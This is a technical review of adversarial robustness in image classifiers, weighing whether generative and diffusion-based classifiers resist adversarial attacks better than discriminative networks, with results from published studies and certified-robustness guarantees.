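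They then tested the network on digits with a planted cue. Each training image had one extra pixel whose position gave away the digit, and the test images didn't have it. The new loss cut the error of the invertible network from 57.1% to 34.7%. In another version, the background texture matched the digit in training but was random in the test, and the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. (The larger improvements that the paper highlights, of up to 38 points, come from comparing the new method with a different network.)

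These experiments show that cross-entropy permits excessive invariance and that a different loss can reduce it. The new loss has a generative part, a likelihood term for $z_n$, but the comparison added this term and the second classifier together, so it doesn't show how much the generative part contributed. The accompanying proof also makes strong assumptions: training removes all information about the label from $z_n$, the attacker's changes don't put any back, and $z_n$ contains nothing that makes the logits more informative when the two are combined.

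A bigger limitation is that the altered images can be very far from the originals. An ordinary adversarial example makes a tiny change that flips the classifier's answer but not the correct label, whereas this experiment makes a large change that flips the correct label and leaves the classifier's answer the same. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one image can fit both descriptions. A picture of a cat with the logits of a dog can be seen as a dog picture altered without affecting the classifier's answer, or as a cat picture that the classifier gets wrong. However, the nearest ordinary photograph of a cat may look quite different, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes too small to notice.

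Reducing one fault can make the other worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist changes up to a size limit were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes within that limit that altered the true class. This makes sense, because a network that learns to ignore every small change will also ignore those that alter the class.

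### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) study small changes to images. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice, and that networks use these patterns because training rewards the use of anything that predicts the label.

For two classes with $y=\pm1$, let a feature $f$ be any function of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image:

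$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

They call a useful feature non-robust if it fails this test. A cross-entropy loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

In their main experiment, they trained a network on images whose labels look wrong. They picked a new label for each training image, then made a tiny adversarial change to the image so that an ordinary network gave it that label. For example, an image might still look exactly like a dog but have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and labels, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

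In one version they picked the new labels at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that might, for example, relabel every dog as "cat". Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

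Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The result for the fixed rule is more striking because a network that learned from the visible shapes would label ordinary dogs "cat" and get nearly everything wrong. The new network must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also holds for real cats. With random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the changes happened to strengthen, but with the fixed rule such features mostly lead to the wrong label.

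Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's final features for the two images matched. A new network trained on the adjusted images in the ordinary way had good accuracy on the original test set, both with and without an attack.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that adversarial vulnerability is not inherently tied to standard training, because the same training on different data produced a fairly robust network. The paper also calls vulnerability "a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm", which sounds like support for the claim. But the paper's contrast is between training for accuracy and training for robustness, and a generative classifier isn't trained for robustness either.

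The classifier in their own mathematical analysis is generative. It fits a normal distribution to each class by maximum likelihood, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, and picks the label under which the input $x$ is more likely. That label is the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives heavy weight to directions in which the data vary little, so a short step in such a direction can flip the label. With unlimited data, this classifier learns the true distribution exactly, but it is still vulnerable whenever that distribution is much narrower in some directions than in others.

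Fragile features probably don't explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses an ensemble of networks to separate adversarial examples that exploit these features from those that don't. It also finds that datasets built to exclude fragile features still contain some. This doesn't affect the result with the wrong labels, which requires only that such features exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, namely that networks store more features than they have room to keep separate.

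### A perfect generative classifier that is easy to fool

A generative classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when it uses the true distribution, as a small example shows. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature $x_1$ equals the label 95% of the time and is otherwise its opposite. Suppose there are 100 weak features, each normally distributed with mean $0.3y$ and variance 1. The features are independent given the label, so the naive Bayes assumption holds exactly.

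The naive Bayes figures below are this reference's own calculation. With the true joint distribution, the log-odds in favour of $y=1$ are

$$\log\frac{p(y=1|x)}{p(y=-1|x)}=x_1\ln 19+0.6\sum_{i=2}^{101}x_i$$

When the true label is 1, the strong feature contributes 2.9 or −2.9. The weak features together contribute 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so they nearly always determine the prediction. The classifier is right 99.95% of the time.

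Now an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.6 in the wrong direction. This shift is smaller than each feature's standard deviation and too small to turn $x_1$ from 1 into −1. But the average contribution of the weak features falls from 18 to −18, and accuracy drops to 0.58%.

No other training method could keep this accuracy and also resist the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on these data, any classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ without the attack has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under it. A classifier that is normally right 99.95% of the time can reach only about 1% under attack. One that uses $x_1$ alone gets 95% with or without the attack, about five points below the first classifier's normal accuracy. Logistic regression, the discriminative counterpart of naive Bayes, would learn the same formula as naive Bayes from unlimited data and be just as easy to fool.

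A generative model would hardly detect this attack by flagging inputs with a low $p(x)$, though people often hope that such models can at least do that. The attack makes the weak features look just like those of an ordinary input from the other class. Only the strong feature is out of place, and this lowers $\log p(x)$ by 2.9 in 95% of cases. But $\log p(x)$ varies between ordinary inputs with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so using it to tell ordinary inputs from altered ones gives an AUROC of only about 0.6.

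The joint distribution does contain a better sign of an attack, which is disagreement between the strong feature and the weak ones. They disagree in about 5% of ordinary inputs and about 95% of altered ones, so rejecting every input where they disagree would catch most attacks but also reject one ordinary input in 20. However, this test requires knowing which feature the attacker can't change, and the density doesn't show which one it is.

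The result also depends on how one measures the size of the change. Moving 100 features by 0.6 each gives a change with a Euclidean length of 6, which equals the distance between the two classes' means on the weak features. By that measure, the attacker has moved the input all the way into the other class. The example counts as an adversarial attack only if it is right to limit the change to each feature separately, and if a person would judge by $x_1$. Photographs may be similar, since a person judges by the shape of the animal and doesn't notice faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels.

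### Limits on the robustness of any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a limit for a much wider range of data. They assume that every image comes from a generator $g$, a function that turns a list $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers into an image. They also assume that $g$ is smooth, so that similar lists give similar images. In the simplest case this means

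$$\|g(z)-g(z')\|\le L\,\|z-z'\|$$

for some constant $L$. The classifier can be anything at all.

A classifier that uses two labels equally often divides the space of lists into two regions, each with half of the probability. According to a theorem about normal distributions, the division with the fewest points near the border is a flat cut through the middle. With a flat cut, the distance from a list to the border is the absolute value of one standard normal number, which is below 2 for 95% of lists. So for any such classifier, at least 95% of lists are within 2 of a list with the other label, and the corresponding images are within $2L$ of each other.

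A typical list has a length of about $\sqrt d$. If $L=1$ and the images are about as long as the lists, a change of size 2 is about 20% of an image's length for $d=100$ and 2% for $d=10{,}000$. With a smooth generator and enough dimensions, every classifier has small adversarial examples, however it was trained.

Real networks are far less robust than this limit allows. For a generator with $d=100$ fitted to CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a change of at most 10% of the image's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of images. For an ordinary network (a Wide ResNet), a change of 0.02% was enough. Adversarial training raised this to 0.2%, but also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 3.9% to 16%. Since the limit allows a 500-fold improvement over the ordinary network, it can't explain why that network is so fragile.

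The theorem also counts every change of label as a success for the attacker, including changes that really turn one kind of object into another. Because the theorem would apply to people too, Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are hard to fool with small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions. A separate generating function for each class, for example, would break the smoothness assumption. But *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) mentions later research that also derives limits for class-dependent generators.

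*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that the best possible classifier has no adversarial examples if each input has one correct label, an attack counts only when it leaves that label unchanged, and the data fill the whole input space. If the data leave gaps, the classifier can have adversarial examples, because its answers in the gaps don't affect its accuracy.

Fawzi and colleagues also give a reason to think that adding a generative model could reduce the problem, even if discriminative training doesn't cause it. They consider a classifier that first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then labels that image. They prove that fooling this classifier on a generated image takes a change at least half as large as the smallest change that leads to another generated image with a different label. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changes restricted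 to generated images had to be about 30 times as large as unrestricted ones (0.59% against 0.02%), so the replacement step should make the network about 15 times as robust. The proof assumes that the classifier can find the nearest generated image exactly, which is a hard search problem.

### Fragile networks on data that allow a robust classifier

To test whether the data or the training causes adversarial examples, we need data for which a robust and accurate classifier is known to exist. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) constructs such data and compares networks with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true $p(x|y)$ for each class and is therefore as accurate as any classifier can be.

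They first worked out when this classifier is robust. If both classes follow round normal distributions of the same width, and the means are far apart compared with that width, the boundary lies halfway between the means. To change how almost any point is classified, an attacker then has to move it about half the distance between the means, no matter how many dimensions there are. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that when two such classes are equally common, the most accurate rule is also the most robust against changes of limited Euclidean length. When one class is rarer, the two rules can differ.

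The optimal classifier becomes fragile when one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Suppose a feature has mean 0 in both classes, but a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 1 in class B. The optimal classifier switches from A to B about 0.03 from the mean, because values farther out are more likely to come from B. A change of about 0.03 is therefore enough to move a typical member of A across the boundary. Richardson and Weiss prove that as the narrow class gets narrower, almost all its points come arbitrarily close to the boundary. They note that this can make even a classifier based on the true generative model arbitrarily vulnerable.

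They fitted a distribution to each of two classes of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new images from these distributions. Each distribution combines many flattened bell curves that cover different kinds of image. The samples are a little blurry but realistic, and their true distribution is known exactly. The experiments included 12 tasks with faces and 3 with digits.

In the symmetric version of the data, all the bell curves had the same small thickness. In the asymmetric version, each class also had one very broad bell curve. Fooling the optimal classifier that told male from female faces took a change with an average length of 3.3 on symmetric data and 0.9 on asymmetric data. Changes shorter than about 1.5 are almost invisible, while changes of around 3 are easy to see.

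They then trained ordinary convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, on the symmetric data. In all 15 tasks the network was accurate but fragile, although a robust classifier existed. More filters, more layers and up to a million training images made no real difference. Here are the average changes needed to fool four classifiers of smiling faces:

| Classifier | Length of change |
|---|---|
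| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A support vector machine is a discriminative method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The linear version's boundary is always flat, which doesn't suit these data. The kernel version's boundary can be curved, because it labels an input by its similarity to certain training examples, and that similarity falls off smoothly with distance.

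The kernel machine was trained on the same images and labels as the network, but it was more than twice as hard to fool. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the claim, since label-only training produced a fairly robust classifier. It's also strong evidence that the data alone didn't cause the network's fragility, at least in this case. Richardson and Weiss attribute it to the way networks learn, and suggest better regularisation, meaning constraints that favour simpler or smoother solutions.

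The results are less clear for real images. The kernel machine was again harder to fool on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but on CIFAR-10 it was on average 7 percentage points less accurate than the network. Some of its robustness may therefore come from ignoring useful but fragile features. The experiments also don't show that a learned generative classifier would match the optimal one, because the optimal classifier used the true distribution instead of estimating it.

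### How training for labels can lead to fragile rules

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of how ordinary training can miss a robust solution. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, and the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt d$. Each label covers about half of the clusters, much as the label "pet" might cover cats, dogs and rabbits.

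A robust network could have a separate unit for each cluster. But Li, Pan and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a small two-layer network produces units that each respond to the average of all the clusters with the same label. These units give the right labels, so the loss is low and further training does little to separate the clusters.

A simplified linear version shows why averaging is fragile. If the classifier compares an input with the average of each label's clusters, and both labels have the same number of clusters, every cluster centre is $\sqrt{d/k}$ from the boundary. The midpoint between two centres is $\sqrt{d/2}$ from each. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, a change of length 10 is enough to defeat the averaging rule, while a rule that separates the clusters could withstand changes of up to about 71. The attack on the averaging rule subtracts a little of every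 cluster centre with the right label and adds a little of every cluster centre with the wrong one.

This supports the idea that predicting labels can be too easy a task. A good model of $p(x|y)$ would have to represent the clusters separately, since points near the average of all the centres are very rare. But Li, Pan and colleagues found a remedy without using a generative model, by training the network to predict which cluster each point belongs to and then combining its predictions into the two original labels. They prove that this gives close to the best possible robustness, and more detailed labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On this account, the original labels are too coarse, and a discriminative model trained on finer labels can solve the problem.

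*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares generative and discriminative training. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns about the distribution of its training images by removing random noise from them. The paper studies two small two-layer networks of similar design, one trained to remove noise and the other to predict labels. Each training image combines a pattern that depends on the label with a random background that doesn't.

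What the networks learn depends on the number of training images $n$ and the strength of the pattern relative to the background (SNR). In the denoising network, the ratio of pattern to background in the weights is proportional to $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, so the weights contain both when this quantity is around 1. The classifier learns almost only the pattern if the quantity is above a certain constant, and almost only the backgrounds of its training images if it is below a smaller constant. This is because the pattern and background components of the classifier's weights grow exponentially at first, so whichever grows faster soon dominates, and by then the loss is already low. In the denoising network, both components grow at a steady rate.

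The claim depends on a mechanism like this one, in which two similar networks learn different things from the same data. However, the proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least like $n^7$, which is already $10^{14}$ for only 100 images. The two networks also differ slightly in how their second layers work. The theorems are about which features a network learns, not how easy it is to fool, and a wider range of features doesn't guarantee robustness. The naive Bayes classifier in the 100-feature example is easy to fool because it uses every feature that carries information about the label.

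## Do generative classifiers resist adversarial attacks better?

Generative classifiers withstood standard attacks on handwritten digits better than ordinary networks did, but most have done badly on photographs, and one misclassified every attacked image. The main exception is a classifier that uses a diffusion model, but its robustness may come as much from the noise it adds to images as from what it has learned about how each class looks.

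### Digits, aeroplanes and frogs

The deep Bayes classifier of Li and colleagues assumes that a hidden code $z$, a short list of numbers, lies behind each image. For a handwritten digit, the code might capture slant and thickness. One network proposes plausible codes for an image and a label, and another computes how probable the image is under a given code. To label an image, the classifier draws $K=10$ codes for each class and estimates

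$$p(x,y)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x,z_k,y)}{q(z_k|x,y)}$$

Here $q$ is the distribution from which the first network draws its codes. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the network drawing some codes more often than others. The classifier then picks the class with the highest estimate.

Li and colleagues tested four generative versions on MNIST. Two of them labelled fewer than half of CIFAR-10's photographs correctly, so for a second test the researchers used the easier task of telling its aeroplanes from its frogs. On both tasks, the generative versions were generally more accurate under attack than discriminative networks with similar hidden codes.

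They were far from immune, though. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the best version kept 31% accuracy on the digits, and the other three kept 6% to 9%. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, with a limit of 0.1 (about 25 of 255 brightness steps), the best version kept 66% and the others 22% to 26%. A variant of PGD that builds up momentum from step to step cut the best version's accuracy to 5% on the digits and 38% on the photographs. Two attacks that both came close to the worst possible change would give similar results, so the PGD figures clearly made this version look more robust than it was.

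Li and colleagues checked whether their classifiers had useless gradients. If so, attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients should beat attacks that do. They trained a substitute network to imitate the classifier, attacked the substitute, and tried the resulting images on the original. They also estimated gradients from small changes in the logits. All of these attacks did worse than PGD. For example, the attack with estimated gradients left the best version with 79% accuracy on digits, while PGD left it with 30% in the same test. This rules out useless gradients, but a better gradient-based attack could still exist.

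Some of the robustness may also have come from the networks' design rather than the training goal. In the best version, the image and the label both depend only on the code, so everything the classifier uses has to pass through a bottleneck. A discriminative network with a similar bottleneck was also fairly robust against FGSM, and shrinking the bottleneck improved robustness against attacks that limit how much each pixel can change.

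A generative classifier can also reject an image instead of labelling it. Li and colleagues rejected an image if $-\log p(x)$ was above a threshold, or if $-\log p(x,y)$ was too high for the predicted label $y$. They used the second test because a cat mislabelled "dog" should be a very improbable picture of a dog. They set the thresholds to reject 5% of ordinary training images. On digits, the tests caught attacks that changed pixels by 0.3 or more, when the damage is already obvious. On aeroplanes and frogs, they missed attacks that changed pixels by at most 0.1, although these changes are visible and usually fooled the classifier. A third test looked for unusual label probabilities and often worked well, but it also works for discriminative classifiers, so it doesn't show that $p(x)$ helps.

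At about the same time, Schott and colleagues (2018) developed analysis by synthesis, an MNIST classifier with a separate generative model for each digit. For a new image, it searches each model for the code that best reproduces the image, then picks the digit whose model fits the image best. According to Li and colleagues, this search uses thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for every combination of image and label.

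In return, the method comes with a robustness guarantee. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) explain in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* that its likelihoods depend on Euclidean distance. In a simplified version, suppose the best "3" the model can produce is 4 units from the input, and the best "8" is 6 units away. A change of length $\delta$ alters each distance by at most $\delta$, so no change shorter than 1 can make "8" the closer match. The argument holds only if the search always finds the best match.

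Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested thirteen defences from leading conferences, including deep Bayes. They got around all thirteen and substantially reduced their accuracy, although nearly all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. They claim only that the original tests were not good enough to show robustness, not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

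One technique they recommend against defences with detectors is to change the attacked image until its internal representation matches that of an ordinary image from another class. This suits attacks on a classifier like deep Bayes, whose logits are the values of $\log p(x,y)$. If an altered cat image has the same logits as an ordinary dog image, it gets the same label. It also has the same $p(x)$, which is the sum of $p(x,y)$ over the labels, so both likelihood tests accept it.

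### Photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues summarise two problems that Fetaya and colleagues (2019) found with generative classifiers on natural images. The first was a trade-off between modelling images well and labelling them accurately. A classifier based on Glow reached only 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 95%. The second was that a meaningless overlay of two photographs got a higher likelihood than either original, so these likelihoods are unlikely to be much use for spotting altered images.

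Zimmermann and colleagues largely solved both problems, but their classifier was still easy to fool. They used a score-based model, a close relative of a diffusion model. It learns the score, which is the direction to change an image to make it more probable, for images with any amount of noise. Following the score gradually turns noise into a picture. Reversing the process turns a picture into noise, and tracking how the process stretches space gives $\log p(x|y)$, much as in a flow. The classifier computes this once for each label.

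On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 95.0% accurate, against 95.4% for a comparable discriminative network. It also modelled the images better than Glow, at 3.11 bits per dimension against 3.53, and gave blends of images lower likelihoods than the originals. But it misclassified all 216 test images under PGD attacks, both when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 and when the whole change could have a Euclidean length of up to 0.5.

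The sample was small because one forward and backward pass through the model took about 90 minutes. This hardly weakens the result, because an attack that succeeds on every image proves that the classifier is fragile, whereas a failure may just be due to a bad attack.

The classifier was only slightly more accurate than the discriminative network on accidental damage such as blur, fog and random noise, averaging 76.2% against 74.4%. Without the noise tests, it was less accurate, at 75.7% against 80.2%. So its only clear advantage was on noise, which a score-based model learns to remove in training.

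Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two reasons why the success on digits didn't carry over. Euclidean distance is a sensible measure of similarity for MNIST, but it matches human perception poorly for photographs. For example, shifting a picture of grass by one pixel changes many pixel values but hardly changes how it looks. The successful digit classifiers also had short hidden codes, while a score-based model's codes are as long as the image.

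A Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, also identifies the similarity measure as critical for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reports that a better one significantly improved generative classifiers. It adds that a powerful generator can reproduce images unlike any in its training data. This could undermine analysis by synthesis, because the model for the wrong class might then reproduce an attacked image well.

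### Classifying with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can learn to remove noise from a picture with the help of a label such as "cat". Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned such a model into a classifier:

1. Add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image $x$, which gives $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sigma_t\varepsilon$. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the balance between image and noise at level $t$.
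2. Give the model the noisy image and a label $y$, and let it predict the noise.
3. Square the difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, and take a weighted average over all noise levels. Call the result $e_y$.
4. Do this for every label, and choose the one with the smallest $e_y$.

The wrong label misleads the model about what lies under the noise, so it should make larger errors. The mathematical justification is that $-e_y$, up to a constant, is a lower bound on $\log p(x|y)$. If the bound is equally tight for every class and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

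$$p(y|x)=\frac{e^{-e_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-e_{y'}}}$$

With errors of 2.0 for "cat" and 3.1 for "dog" and no other labels, "cat" gets a probability of 0.75.

Chen and colleagues also cleaned up each image before classifying it. They changed the image in five small steps, by at most 8/255 per pixel, to reduce the model's error when the model is given no label. This should move the image towards higher $p(x)$ and undo some of the attacker's changes.

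They tested the methods on 512 images from CIFAR-10. Most of the attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection that counts an image as correct only if the classifier survives every attack in it. They also tried an attack that warps the image slightly instead of changing the brightness of pixels. These are the accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | 8/255 per pixel | Length 0.5 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
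| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Score-based classifier | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Clean-up, then diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| Clean-up, then ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The adversarial training used changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and extra images from a diffusion model. The resulting network resisted the kind of attack it was trained on well, but not warping. The diffusion classifier wasn't trained on any attack, yet it did better on two of the three. Warping didn't reduce its accuracy, which could also mean that the attack didn't work properly on this kind of model.

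With perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, though, the diffusion classifier alone was only about half as accurate as the adversarially trained network. Most of the improvement came from the clean-up step, which worked nearly as well when applied before an ordinary discriminative network. Knowledge of $p(x)$ may therefore help even if the classifier is discriminative.

The lead over adversarial training has also shrunk. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports an adversarially trained network with 72.0% accuracy at 8/255 and 95.1% without an attack. The 75.7% was measured on only 512 test images, so it has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues found a larger advantage, 53.1% against 42.7%, but they used only 128 images. On Restricted ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and 256 images,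 the figures were 58.4% and 56.6%.

Labelling an image is slow because the model has to run once for every combination of label and noise level. The diffusion classifier took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card, compared with about 0.01 seconds for an ordinary network. Chen and colleagues then trained a version that predicts the noise for all ten labels at once, which cut the time for clean-up and classification together from 9.9 to 1.4 seconds. The table shows results for this faster version. The slower version was 80.1% accurate at 8/255.

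### Why random defences can look too strong

If a classifier adds fresh noise every time it runs, the gradient that an attacker follows is partly random. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1, but the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 10. The measured gradient then has the right sign only 54% of the time, so the attacker changes the pixel in the wrong direction almost half the time.

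The remedy is to average the gradient over many runs. With $r$ for the random numbers in a run and $f_r(x)$ for the resulting output,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 1, and the sign is then right 84% of the time. Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT).

Long computations also make defences hard to test. Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, and for a defence that runs a large network a hundred times, these can exceed the available memory. Testers may then use an approximate gradient that is too inaccurate to guide the attack. The gradient can also shrink towards zero or become extremely large over so many steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of standard attacks on diffusion-based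 defences to these problems and to randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also warns that randomness may make a defence seem more robust than it is.

DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. In the original test, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.3% against perturbations of up to 8/255. Chen and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 44.5% by using exact gradients, averaged over 10 runs at each step. They computed these gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all. *ADBM* (2024) also used full gradients averaged over many runs, and reported 45.8% accuracy for one version of DiffPure and 41.2% for another.

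Chen and colleagues noticed that some of the attacker's pattern survived the diffusion model's clean-up and made the ordinary classifier after it mislabel the image. The attacks did not make the diffusion model turn the image into one of another class. In a separate comparison, replacing the ordinary classifier with their diffusion classifier raised accuracy from 53.5% to 69.9%, which is some evidence that the generative classifier itself adds robustness.

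Averaging also weakened a more recent claim. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to images, passed them through a diffusion model trained without labels, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal features. They reported robustness "for free", without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one version scored 46% under AutoAttack, while a conventional network scored zero.

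They also reported that the same version scored only 33% under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. A classifier can't score higher against all of AutoAttack than against one of its attacks unless the test is flawed or different random draws favoured it. When Huang and colleagues averaged the gradients over several runs, the score fell from 46.0% to 17.3%.

Diffusion features do seem to be somewhat robust. Huang and colleagues fixed the noise so that randomness couldn't hide anything, and the features still resisted very small changes better than those of an ordinary network. But they were not competitive without adversarial training. They were also only a modest head start for it. Adversarially training the diffusion network's own encoder gave 55.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 55.3% for a standard network that started from scratch. (Accuracy without an attack improved more, from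 84.6% to 87.8%.)

The same paper explains that RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation while labelling an image. Adaptive attacks frequently break such defences, and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. The diffusion classifier with clean-up uses both randomness and optimisation.

### How well has the diffusion classifier been tested?

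Chen and colleagues tested their method more carefully than most. They calculated the gradient several times, and the gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 (1 would mean identical directions). When they averaged the gradient over 5 or 10 runs, accuracy on 64 images stayed at 68.75%, so randomness in the gradient probably doesn't explain the result.

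The clean-up is harder to test because it already follows a gradient, so attacking it requires second derivatives. The main tests ran the clean-up normally but computed the attacker's gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Memory limits allowed an exact calculation only for a version with one clean-up step. That version scored 69.5% with exact gradients and 69.9% with the approximation, which is reassuring, but no test attacked the five-step version with exact gradients.

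They also tried the attack from Tramèr and colleagues that copies the class scores of an ordinary image. The classifier scored 90.0% under this attack, slightly more than without one. The attack probably needed better tuning for this defence, so its failure is not evidence of robustness.

The result for the clean-up in front of an ordinary network is more worrying. At each clean-up step, the method measures the noise-prediction error at a single random noise level. When Chen and colleagues used the average over all levels instead, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 71.7% to 2.3%, although the two calculations agree on average. They attribute the drop to random levels smoothing out weak spots, and say they had already averaged over the randomness. But the drop looks a lot like what would happen if the randomness were making attacks harder to find. The same change lowered the slower diffusion classifier's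 accuracy only from 80.1% to 73.2%, so the doubt applies mainly to the clean-up with the ordinary network.

An experiment in the appendix gives the best evidence that the training goal matters. Chen and colleagues trained the version with ten simultaneous outputs to classify images, using a cross-entropy loss, instead of to predict noise. It reached 82.5% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under attack. The network and the noise were the same, so neither can be enough to make a classifier robust. The result also shows that the researchers' attacks can break a classifier of this kind. However, the network overfitted its training images, and they say they don't understand why changing the goal had such a drastic effect.

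Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They derived the best possible diffusion model for a given set of images and found that it was 100% accurate under attack, but the set included the test images with their correct labels. The resulting classifier compares an input with known examples from each class, and a slightly altered test image is very close to its own original. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would resist attacks on images it hasn't seen.

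The comparison with the score-based classifier also fits poorly with the idea that a better density brings more robustness. The two classifiers use closely related models. The score-based one calculates $\log p(x|y)$ more directly but got 0% accuracy against changes of length 0.5, while the diffusion classifier uses only a lower bound and got 77%. An obvious difference is that the diffusion classifier averages its errors over many noisy copies of the image.

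### What the guarantees cover

Failed attacks, however many, can't prove that a classifier is robust, so Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) sought a proof for theirs in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. They showed that its label probabilities can change only gradually as the image changes, because averaging a function over Gaussian noise smooths out any sudden jumps.

The proof requires the network's outputs to stay within the range of pixel values, but it doesn't require the network to have learned the distribution of images well. An untrained network could satisfy the same bound, although it would be useless as a classifier. Training adds a clear gap between the right label and the others, and a larger gap gives a larger guarantee. The bound can never cover changes longer than 0.39, and on average it covered only those up to 0.156.

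For a stronger guarantee, the team used randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. The method adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, labels each copy, and takes a vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$ on a noisy copy, and every other label at most $p_B$, then no change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

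can alter the winner. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the guarantee reaches a length of 0.64.

Smoothing works well only if the classifier can label very noisy images, and most can't. Diffusion models are trained on noisy images, so the team adapted the classifier to estimate $p(y|x_t)$ for a noisy image directly. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee the right label against every change of length 0.25 for 82.2% of test images, 0.5 for 70.7%, and 0.75 for 54.5%. The previous best method, which also used a diffusion model but only to remove noise before a discriminative network labelled the image, scored 4 to 6 percentage points lower.

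These guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the 2023 method with clean-up. They hold only with high probability, because the method estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a limited number of votes. They also don't cover warping or the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a length of about 1.74, more than twice the largest of the three limits.

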